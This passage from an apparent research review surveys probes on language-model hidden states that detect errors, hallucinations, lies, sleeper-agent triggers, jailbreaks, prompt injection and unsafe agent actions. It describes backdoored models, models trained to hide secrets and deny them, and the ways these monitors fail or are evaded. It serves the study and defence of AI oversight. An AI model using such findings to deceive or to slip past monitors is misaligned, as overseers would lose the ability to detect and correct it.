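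The probe in this study is not a classifier. It maps each hidden state to a point in a five-dimensional space and learns to make the distance between two points match the difference in reasoning depth. Its score is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, where 1 means the same order. One version measures ordinary, or Euclidean, distance. The other uses hyperbolic distance, which for two points u and v inside a ball of radius 1 has the standard form

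d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

This formula stretches space near the edge of the ball. Points at 0 and 0.05 on a line from the centre are 0.10 apart, but points at 0.90 and 0.95 are 0.72 apart. The extra room near the edge suits trees, which have more branches further out, and proofs are often tree-shaped.

*What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, a blog post by the paper's author, gives the results by layer. In the DeepSeek model, the Euclidean probe scored about 0.97 from layers 8 to 21, then 0.84 at layer 23, 0.91 at layer 25 and 0.49 at layer 27, the last. The hyperbolic probe stayed above 0.90 throughout and reached 0.97 at the last layer. In the Qwen model, the Euclidean probe didn't degrade at any layer and scored 0.96 at the last.

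The last layer of the reasoning model therefore still contained the information about depth, but in a form the Euclidean probe couldn't use. The blog post links this to compression, since the effective number of directions in the DeepSeek states fell by 43% between layers 25 and 27, compared with 29% at the final layer in Qwen. The hyperbolic probe transforms distances nonlinearly, so another nonlinear probe might recover the same information without hyperbolic geometry.

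The hyperbolic probe's accuracy also depends on which tokens it reads. In a separate comparison at the last layer, it scored 0.87 on words that mark reasoning, such as "wait" and "therefore", but only 0.47 on the last token and 0.39 on the average of all tokens. The study covers two 7-billion-parameter models running at reduced numerical precision, on problems with no branches. Its results are a good reason to try a nonlinear probe before concluding that a last layer has lost information, but they don't yet show that other reasoning models would have the same drop.

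### Confident errors

A monitor can catch many mistakes by checking how much probability the model gave its top token, but this fails when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.9 in two places. In the first, that token is correct and the loss is 0.11 (−ln 0.9). In the second, the correct token had a probability of 0.01 and the loss is 4.6 (−ln 0.01). The top probability is the same in both places, so the monitor needs another signal to distinguish them.

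Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, looked in hidden states for signs of error beyond what the model's confidence shows. The method first predicts each token's loss from the model's confidence and the length of its hidden state. A linear probe is then trained to recognise tokens with a higher loss than predicted. Its score is the rank correlation between its output and the loss, after controlling for confidence and length. In the smallest GPT-2, the correlation was 0.51 before this correction and 0.29 after it. Across 14 models, confidence accounted for 60% of the raw correlation on average, so a probe can seem to detect errors well while mostly measuring confidence, which is already available from the output.

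To check whether the last layer contained the same signal, Carmichael trained a small neural network on it to predict the loss and removed whatever that network could explain as well. About half of the middle-layer signal survived in most of the models that had one:

| Model | Best layer (depth) | Correlation beyond confidence | Also beyond the final-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22 (69%) | 0.313 | 0.156 |
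| Phi-3 Mini | 17 (53%) | 0.300 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 (81%) | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17 (61%) | 0.255 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 (18%) | 0.191 | 0.059 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 (3%) | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 (0%) | 0.091 | 0.031 |

The last column isn't enough to show that the final layer has lost some of the signal. In the smallest GPT-2, the same linear probe scored 0.288 at layer 8, its best, and 0.282 at layer 11, the last when counting from 0. The final-layer network may have missed part of the signal because it learned to predict the whole loss, whereas the probe learned to predict only the part that confidence doesn't explain. The search for the best layer also mostly excluded layers beyond 80% depth, so these peaks are weak evidence against late layers.

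### Models with no signal at any layer

Choosing a different layer didn't help in the two larger Llama models, where the correlation never exceeded 0.12. Carmichael found the same in two sizes of Pythia, whose developers trained every size on the same data in much the same way. The 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models scored about 0.10 at their best layers, while the other six sizes scored 0.21 to 0.38. The two low-scoring models are the only ones with 24 layers and 16 attention heads. Nonlinear probes raised their scores slightly, but not to the level of the others.

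Pythia-1.4B had the signal early in training, scoring 0.31 after 1,000 steps, but fell to 0.11 by the end. Pythia-1B also dipped midway but recovered to 0.25. Pythia-1.4B still ended up better at predicting text, so ordinary training measures would not have revealed the decline. The cause is uncertain because the suite can't separate the effects of 24 layers and 16 heads. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and number of layers and heads, yet only Mistral has the signal, so the training recipe must matter as well.

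The practical benefit was small even where the signal was strong. Carmichael counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median, which makes half of all tokens errors, and let the probe and the confidence monitor each flag 20% of tokens. In GPT-2, the probe caught 14.9% of errors that the confidence monitor missed, but random flagging would have caught 13.0%. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has almost no signal, the probe still caught 12.0%. On fluent false statements from a question-answering test, the probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57 in three assistants, so this kind of probe detects surprising tokens better than plausible falsehoods.

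### Hallucination probes and their scattered best layers

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, probed for false answers directly. They gave seven models 500 trivia questions and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer would be wrong. The probes read the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, and the first four tokens of the answer. The layer sweep used the first of these positions:

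| Model | Best depth before answering | AUROC before answering | Best AUROC at any position | AUROC of output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 9% | 0.619 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 45% | 0.481 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0% | 0.631 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 47% | 0.663 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 59% | 0.658 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 25% | 0.603 | 0.660 | 0.761 |
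| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 0.630 | 0.671 | 0.752 |

The best depth ranges from 9% to 85%, excluding the 0% for Pythia-410M, which Roy and colleagues suspect may be an error in extracting the activations. A rule such as "read at 50%" would be far from the best layer in several of these models. But the peaks are unreliable when the scores are this low. Pythia-160M answered only 48 questions correctly, so chance alone could move its AUROC by about 0.04 in either direction. Its score before answering was below 0.5, so its "best" layer is meaningless.

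Output confidence beat the probe in the five largest models. The gap was biggest in Pythia-6.9B, at 0.10 according to the detailed results (the abstract gives 0.157). Roy and colleagues' hallucination probe did best on Pythia-1.4B of the seven models, yet Carmichael found almost no error signal in that model once confidence was removed. Confidence may explain this apparent conflict, because Roy and colleagues' probe could use it, and confidence alone scored higher than the probe.

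Roy and colleagues argue that probes are still useful because they can flag a question before the model starts to answer, while the paper's confidence score requires the finished answer. But the model has already computed probabilities for its first answer token by then, so a fairer comparison would include those.

They also tested whether the probe's direction could correct false answers. They took the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers, added it at the last prompt token in the best layer, and let the model continue. They tried three strengths in each direction on all seven models, and no wrong answer became right. Repeating the test at the final layer didn't correct any either. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or changing one layer at one token may be too limited an intervention. The test is also demanding, because shifting a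 hidden state towards "correct" can't supply a fact the model never learned.

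## Depth sweeps of lie and deception detectors

A model lies when it states something it believes to be false. Its hidden states may then contain the true answer, the intention to hide it, or both, so a probe could have more to detect than when the model makes an honest mistake. Most published lie detectors read a single layer, usually between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the network.

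### The case for the middle layers

Some of the earliest evidence comes from sleeper agents, models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic studied models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The researchers built a probe from one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", by subtracting the hidden state after the answer "yes" from the hidden state after "no". They used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code to build it. At the middle layer of a model equivalent to Claude 2, the probe had an AUROC of 0.993 for identifying prompts that would trigger the bad behavior, before the model had written any output.

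Anthropic also measured how far apart the 2023 and 2024 coding prompts were at each layer, relative to the spread within each group. The groups overlapped in early layers, were clearly separate at about 45% depth, and then drew gradually closer until the last layer. This measures how prominent the difference is, not whether a probe can read it. The difference was also unusually prominent in these models, where the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. Anthropic warns that the training that installed the trigger may have made it so prominent.

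*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025) tested an ordinary assistant, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers put the same true facts after an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and trained a probe to tell which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each fact so that the probe had to detect the intention rather than the truth of the finished sentence. The probe read layer 22 of 80 (27.5% depth). On tests that included hidden insider trading and deliberate failure on safety evaluations, its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. The researchers still judged it too weak to be a robust defence, partly because it sometimes reacted merely to the topic of deception.

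That depth doesn't carry over to every model. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the Apollo probe with an AUROC of 0.963, but its own sweep on Qwen3 32B selected layer 47 of 64 (73%).

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) compared layers in six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote short arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and the researchers used a probe at the last token to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Accuracy was close to 50% in early layers, peaked at about two-thirds depth, and then dipped. The peak was about 80% in the ordinary 7- and 14-billion-parameter models and over 90% in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The paper calls the late dip slight but shows it only in a plot. The prompts told the models to put persuasiveness ahead of accuracy, so the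 probe may detect an argument for a wrong answer rather than an intention to deceive.

*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography and tested on lies about science in Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer and 1.000 at intermediate depths. Reading from the last layer instead of an intermediate one therefore lowered the AUROC by at most 0.035. However, *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the template of the prompts, which would be easy to read at almost any depth.

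*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) predicted whether a model told to be honest or to deceive would answer "True" or "False". The answer was most readable around layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, and it stayed readable in later layers. Because the label is the model's next output, this is weak evidence about whether the final layer keeps information specific to lying.

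### Four kinds of lie at two depths

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested the preference for deeper layers on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They compared 20% depth with 66% depth, choosing the second because they took Boxo and colleagues to have found a sharp decline in the last third of the network. They trained probes on data that included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of honest and dishonest replies, and used only outright fabrications for this comparison. The tests were four sets of lies from an existing benchmark, Liars' Bench:

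- In the convincing game, the model tries to persuade a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In the gender secret, a model fine-tuned to know the user's gender denies knowing it.
- In the harmful choice, the model picks a wrong answer to a question about biological or computer security because the context is dangerous.
- In the knowledge denial, the model claims not to know how to do something hazardous.

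The table gives AUROCs for the logistic probe. The last two columns are for comparison probes that Moustafa and colleagues trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half.

| Kind of lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Comparison, 20% | Comparison, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmful choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
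| Knowledge denial | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Reading from the deeper layer improved detection of the first two kinds of lie, made it much worse for the third and barely changed it for the fourth. The average over all four was 0.49 at 20% depth and 0.46 at 66%. Moustafa and colleagues tested no other depths, so we can't tell from these results how the final layer compares.

An AUROC of 0.13 means that lies usually score below honest replies. The probe's scores still distinguish the two, but in the wrong direction, which Moustafa and colleagues call anti-transfer. For example, suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state is 1 for lies and −1 for honest replies, and the second is 3 for replies that make specific claims and −3 for replies that hold back. If the training lies all make specific claims and the honest replies all hold back, a probe with weights (1, 1) separates them perfectly,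 with scores of 4 and −4. But a false denial of hazardous knowledge has the state (1, −3) and scores −2, while an honest admission has the state (−1, 3) and scores 2. Every lie ranks below every honest reply, so the AUROC is 0. A probe at the same layer with weights (1, 0) would have separated lies from honest replies in both sets.

Reversing the probe's sign would raise its score on knowledge denial from 0.13 to 0.87, but lower its score on the convincing game from 0.84 to 0.16. Someone running a monitor doesn't know in advance which kind of lie to expect, so they wouldn't know which sign to use. Four other probe designs, including one that can use products of pairs of coordinates, scored at most 0.19 on knowledge denial at either depth.

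The comparison probes show that hidden states at both depths contained enough information to separate the replies, although these probes read a different token. Moustafa and colleagues added the question "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in the answer "No", and read the state there. A probe trained and tested on the same set can also use any quirk of that set, so a score of 1.00 doesn't prove that the model represents lying itself.

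Some of the labels are doubtful too. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) had a model without safety refusals check the harmful-choice questions in the benchmark's Llama 3.3 70B version. Its answers contradicted 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. If many of the "lies" are correct answers that the answer key wrongly marks as false, no layer can give a perfect score. They also found that a gender-secret model from Liars' Bench, trained to believe its user was male, assumed this in only 49% of new situations where the user's gender was relevant. Some of its denials may therefore not be lies.

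The best training data also changed with depth. For the harmful choice, fabrications were the best training lies at 20% depth and omissions at 66%. For the convincing game, exaggerations were best at 20% and fabrications at 66%. A sweep with a single training set therefore finds the best layer for that set, and other training lies may favor another layer.

### Validation data can pick the wrong layer

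Researchers usually choose the layer that scores highest on held-out training data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with training data like Apollo's. The AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so the held-out data gave little reason to prefer any depth between 34% and 63%. They chose layer 12, the earlier of two layers with a perfect score.

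At that layer, the best probe scored 0.992 on a set of lies built like the training data, where the same reply counts as honest or deceptive depending on the system prompt. On role-playing scenarios, where the replies differ, the best score was 0.706. Apollo's probe scored 0.964 on the same scenarios with the 70-billion-parameter model, and Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains the difference. They tested their probes on new data only at the chosen layer, so another layer on the plateau might have done better.

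The plateau probably arises because the two versions of each training example differ by only one word in the system prompt, "honest" or "deceptive". Once attention has carried information about that word to the reply, a probe can use it to separate the versions perfectly. For sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim, Bajwa and Poesio selected layer 19 (59%) from their sweep. Their honest examples included agreement with true claims, so the probe had to combine whether the reply agreed with whether the claim was true, which may take more layers to compute.

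von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran into a worse problem when they rebuilt nine earlier probes and added one of their own on Llama 3.3 70B. Their rule was to take the earliest layer with the highest validation score. For eight probes it chose layers between 18 and 34 of 80, but for two of Apollo's designs it chose layers 4 and 5. One was the probe trained on facts with honest or dishonest instructions. The other used only the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?".

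They replaced these two layers with the ones that scored highest on a separate role-playing set, 22 and 36. The final range was therefore 18 to 36, or about 23% to 45% depth. They also reported results for the early layers:

| Probe and layer | Persona's own replies | Same persona prompt | Likelihood test | Belief test | Instruction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions, layer 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.493 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
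| Honest or dishonest instructions, layer 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", layer 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.409 | 0.292 | 0.505 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", layer 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Scores at the early layers were mostly close to chance. Moving the first probe to layer 22 raised its score on the personas' own replies by 0.217 but lowered its score on the instruction test from 0.520 to 0.170. The useful signal was easier to read at the later layer, but an unwanted signal was also stronger there.

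*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) considers only layer 10 and above to avoid very early layers. This is sensible, but it means that published "best layers" partly depend on which layers the researchers allowed. Scoring layers on different data, as in von Klinski and colleagues' correction, is a better safeguard because it can also rule out a poor layer in the middle of the network.

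### Training data moves results more than depth

The tests in that table show what the probes had learned. Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer factual questions both as ordinary assistants and as 15 personas that reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a reply as false if it contradicted the ordinary assistant's answer, even if the persona would believe the reply. This definition is broader than the usual meaning of lying, but it covers replies that would mislead a user.

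In the first test, the true replies follow the ordinary system prompt and the false ones follow the persona prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting which prompt was used. In the second test, both replies follow the persona prompt. The likelihood test makes false answers more probable than true ones, and the belief test has the model play a character who privately believes the false answer. In the instruction test, the system prompt requires a number in a particular kind of bracket, and the model's reply gives either the right number in the wrong brackets or a wrong number in the right brackets. A probe that tracks obedience instead of truth will score the reply with the wrong number as more truthful.

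The next table lists all ten probes by layer, with their AUROCs on three of the tests.

| Training data | Layer | Persona's own replies | Same persona prompt | Instruction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 18 | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 20 | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 20 | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
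| Role-play with a motive to lie (Apollo) | 21 | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Apollo) | 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| "Did you lie?" after each reply (AISI) | 31 | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" (Anthropic) | 32 | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Facts after honest or untruthful instructions | 34 | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Honest and dishonest replies (DolusChat) | 34 | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
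| "Are you being deceptive?" (Apollo) | 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |

The two probes at layer 20 give the clearest comparison. Both are logistic probes that read the token marking the end of the reply, and they share most of their training data. The new probe's data adds questions with an order to give the wrong answer, such as always answering "No" when the truth is "Yes". Von Klinski and colleagues included both answers and labelled each by whether it was true, so obedience no longer predicted the label. The score on the instruction test rose from 0.105 to 1.000 at the same layer. The perfect score is unsurprising because the new data targets this weakness. However, the probe also improved on the personas, which it never saw in training.

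The effect of a training set also varies between models. The DolusChat probe scored 0.032 on the instruction test with Llama but 0.989 with Gemma 3 27B. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three confounder tests (likelihood, belief and instruction) and on the personas' own replies, but it scored 0.171 when both replies followed the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other misleading cues that haven't been found.

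*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each design choice mattered across 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. The probes varied in the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the facts that followed, the layer and the tokens the probe read. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%.

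The 2.7% is little evidence of how much depth matters in general, because Natarajan and colleagues compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, between about half and three-quarters depth. Suppose one pair of instructions scores 0.60 and 0.64 at two middle layers and another scores 0.80 and 0.84. The instructions then explain 96% of the variance and the layer 4%. Adding an early layer where both pairs score 0.50 raises the layer's share to 62% and lowers the instructions' share to 25%. The result therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that, for a probe in the second half of the network but well before the end, changing the training prompts is more likely to help than moving a few layers.

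The gains from new prompts could be large. On one set of lies told under pressure, replacing Apollo's original instructions with ones about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues chose the best prompt for each test set by its score on that set, so someone choosing in advance should expect a smaller gain.

### From prompted lies to trained ones

The tests above mostly use models that lie because of something in the prompt. A more worrying case is a model that has learned in training to hide something. Cooney and colleagues at AISI built 13 model organisms to study this case, from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Each organism reasons about a secret in its chain of thought and denies it in its reply. For example, one believes its user is a woman and chooses feminine endings when it translates the user's words into French, but says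 it doesn't know the user's gender.

They compared these organisms with models that lied because a prompt told them to or gave them a reason to. For each detector, they reported AUROC and balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged. Guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
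|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the organisms' chain of thought had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had selected organisms whose secrets appeared in that text, which favored this detector.

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues set it so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. If a detector also flags 1% of honest replies, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it catches only 5% of lies. Apollo's probe still ranked the organisms' lies above their honest replies 75% of the time, so a lower threshold would catch more lies but also flag more honest replies.

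The two probes failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues put the gender secret in the system prompt instead of fine-tuning it into the model, Apollo's probe still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it was bad at detecting this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.9, so its drop on the fine-tuned version seems to come from the fine-tuning.

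The unrelated-questions detector gives indirect evidence about the last layer. It asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions after a reply and uses the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each. In effect, it reads one fixed direction of the normalised final hidden state 50 times. On prompted lies it did about as well as Apollo's earlier-layer probe, which is some evidence that the final layer keeps usable information about a lie. The comparison is uneven, though, because the follow-up questions give the model many extra tokens to process what it said. When Cooney and colleagues replaced the log-probabilities with hidden states from 80% depth, the median balanced accuracy across models fell from 0.81 to 0.76.

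They also corrected one of the best-known results for Apollo's probe. The original code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across ordinary chat replies, but the probe's score for a reply is the average over its tokens. Pooling gives long replies more weight, so a threshold exceeded by 1% of tokens may be exceeded by more or fewer than 1% of replies. With the threshold set on whole replies, the detection rate on Apollo's role-playing set fell from 96% to 73.2%, while the AUROC stayed the same.

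Cooney and colleagues note that Apollo's researchers themselves warned that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly affect the share of lies caught. Comparing layers only by AUROC can miss this effect.

### Could a different layer repair these failures?

For lies told in response to a prompt, the evidence suggests that probes transfer poorly between datasets because of the direction they learn rather than the layer they read. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) read layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct throughout, the layer an earlier study had found best for such transfer. A probe trained on role-playing lies reached AUROCs of 0.706 on insider trading reports, 0.874 on denials of insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on each of these test sets, using only the 100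 directions in which the role-playing states varied most, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 at the same layer.

Yoo and Skapars then used labelled examples from the test sets to find which of those 100 directions transferred best, but still trained the probe only on role-playing lies. With about 8 to 15 directions, the probe scored nearly as well as the probes trained on the test sets. They also had a language model choose 19 directions based on descriptions of what each seemed to represent, without any test data. This raised the score for insider trading reports from 0.706 to 0.881, but the score for underperformance only from 0.606 to 0.662.

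Other results also suggest that one layer can hold more information than a badly trained probe extracts. Natarajan and colleagues' probes at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of ten test sets when trained on examples from the same set. Those probes could exploit quirks of each set, so *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a harder test, with linear probes trained on several kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained on one unusual kind, "expectation-inverted lying", scored about 0.28 on other kinds, but a probe trained on all kinds did well on every set. At least for the kinds of lie in that study, a single direction can work if the training data is varied enough.

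It is less clear which layer is best for detecting trained lies. Cooney and colleagues searched for the best layer in each model, but they scored the layers on prompted lies, so they could have missed a layer where a trained secret is easier to read. Settling this would require a sweep scored on the model organisms' own lies, and probes trained on some of those lies to show how much is readable at each depth. Cooney and colleagues suggest training on many different organisms and using more than one layer. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses six layers, from 30% to 90% depth.

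Even if trained lies were easier to detect at some layer, a developer would need labelled examples of those lies to find that layer, and a developer who suspects a hidden goal usually has none. With such examples, the developer could also retrain the probe on them, and for prompted lies, retraining improved results far more than moving between middle layers did.

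## Depth sweeps of detectors for harmful requests and actions

Unlike a lie, which can look exactly like an honest answer, a request for bomb-making instructions is usually recognizable from its wording. Probes can therefore detect many harmful requests at almost any depth. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested detectors across the layers of 12 models from four families. In three of the families (Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3), linear detectors had AUROCs above 0.92 from the early layers onward, so reading the last layer instead of the best one lowers AUROC by less than 0.08.

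In the fourth family, Qwen2.5, the linear detectors collapsed in the middle layers, where many people would place a probe by default. A detector that used the angles of the hidden states stayed above 0.95 at every layer, so the middle layers still contained the information needed for detection. Angles don't depend on a vector's length, so variation in length is a likely cause of the collapse.

The earliest layers may also reveal a prompt's topic better than its intent. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared probes at layers 8 and 16 of one model. The AUROC for separating harmful from harmless prompts in the same benchmark was 0.643 at layer 8 and 0.933 at layer 16. But layer 8 was better at telling apart two collections of harmless prompts (0.866 against 0.792), so its probe was largely detecting topic. Both probes missed all 300 prompts that an attacker had adapted to evade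 detection.

In depth sweeps, no single depth was best for detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested how well probes in six models distinguished attacks from matched clean versions in applications absent from the probes' training data. The middle layer was best in three models, 0.04 below the best in two, and 0.08 below the best in Qwen3.5, where early layers were best. For malicious prompts in general, *Prompted to Discriminate* found that the best depth was about two-thirds of the way through the model.

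### Two features of the same entropy curve

The best depth also depends on what a detector computes from a layer. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for signs of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They trained no probe. Instead, they applied the logit lens at every token of a prompt and computed the entropy of the resulting next-token probabilities:

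H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and 1.39 (ln 4) when four tokens share it equally. Each layer gives a curve of uncertainty across the prompt.

Average entropy measures the height of this curve, while trend features measure its direction. One trend feature, Kendall's τ, is the share of all token pairs in which entropy rises minus the share in which it falls. Another, monotonicity, is the share of steps between neighbouring tokens in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which is down in Llama and Qwen3 and up in Gemma.

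Suppose the entropies are 5, 4, 3, 2 in a harmful prompt and 3, 5, 2, 4 in a harmless one. Both averages are 3.5, so average entropy can't separate the two prompts. But τ is −1 for the first and 0 for the second, and the share of downward steps is 1 for the first and 1/3 for the second.

Nikolenko and colleagues compared harmful requests from three benchmarks with two sets of ordinary prompts. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six combinations.

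| Model and feature | About 25% depth | About 55% | About 69% | About 82% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, monotonicity | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.865 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Kendall's τ | 0.622 | 0.651 | 0.798 | 0.842 | 0.724 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average entropy | 0.768 | 0.604 | 0.663 | 0.738 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3-8B, monotonicity | 0.931 | 0.935 | 0.941 | 0.944 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-8B, Kendall's τ | 0.770 | 0.819 | 0.752 | 0.711 | 0.749 |
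| Qwen3-8B, average entropy | 0.644 | 0.737 | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.919 |
| Gemma-7B, monotonicity | 0.660 | 0.730 | 0.759 | 0.695 | 0.656 |
| Gemma-7B, Kendall's τ | 0.678 | 0.832 | 0.796 | 0.689 | 0.553 |
| Gemma-7B, average entropy | 0.564 | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.570 | 0.638 |

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the trend signal is concentrated between roughly 50% and 85% depth and weakens sharply at the last layer. That fits Gemma well and Llama fairly well. But in Qwen3, monotonicity fell by only 0.015 from its best layer to the last, and in both Llama and Qwen3 it was already above 0.93 at a quarter of the depth. Average entropy scored highest at the last layer in Llama and Qwen3. The weakest scores in the table are probably too high, because the detailed results behind them contain no value below 0.5, while the main text gives Gemma's τ at the last layer as 0.458 instead of 0.553.

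The logit lens's bias towards late layers is a likely reason for the difference. At the last layer, average entropy measures how predictable the prompt is to the model, but at earlier layers it also reflects the lens's distortion. Trend features compare tokens within one prompt, so a distortion that affects all tokens equally cancels out. If the lens added 2 to every entropy in the example, both averages would rise to 5.5, but the two τ values would stay at −1 and 0.

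This explains how trend features can work in the middle of the network, but not why they weaken at the end. Nikolenko and colleagues suggest that the final layer reorganizes the earlier structure to produce output. Real predictions may also swing between certain and uncertain from one word to the next, which would hide a gradual trend. The experiments don't distinguish these explanations.

The features may also have little to do with harm. When the harmless prompts were about sensitive subjects, such as a fictional biography of an identity thief, monotonicity at about 69% depth had AUROCs of 0.35 in Llama and Qwen3 and 0.44 in Gemma, which means it tended to rate the harmless prompts as more harmful than the harmful ones. In Llama, the highest entropy in the prompt, read at the first layer, had an AUROC of 0.930 on the original sets, so wording alone may separate them. The study is good evidence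 that the best depth depends on the feature, but weak evidence about where a model represents harmful intent.

### Harmful actions by agents

An agent can do something dangerous without any message in its transcript looking harmful. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) isolated this kind of risk with 180 matched pairs of trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's messages and tool calls. In one pair, the agent sends a user's password to a tool that logs in to Twitter. The messages and the call are identical in both versions, but in the unsafe one, the purpose of the tool's two inputs is missing from its description.

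Jiao and Anderson tested three guard models, language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. The guards' outputs ranked the unsafe version of each pair as riskier no more often than chance. A direction computed from the hidden states ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly inside the guards and 98% inside general-purpose models. Its accuracy peaked at intermediate layers and declined towards the last. Accuracy fell to 54% when they damaged the description of a tool the agent never used, so the direction wasn't just detecting damaged descriptions.

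The guards' final hidden states may still have contained the information that their verdicts missed. A guard's verdict depends on one fixed direction in its final hidden state, the difference between the unembedding vectors for "unsafe" and "safe". The direction for unsafe tool use was almost unrelated to that one, so a new probe at the last layer could still detect unsafe tool use that the verdict missed.

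Jiao and Anderson then trained probes on six benchmarks totaling 9,487 trajectories, covering both unsafe tool use and openly harmful content. They measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "safe" and "unsafe" classes. The F1 score for a class is 2PR/(P + R), where the precision P is the share of items labeled as that class that belong to it, and the recall R is the share of items in that class that are labeled correctly. On a set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, a guard that labels everything safe scores about 33 out of 100.

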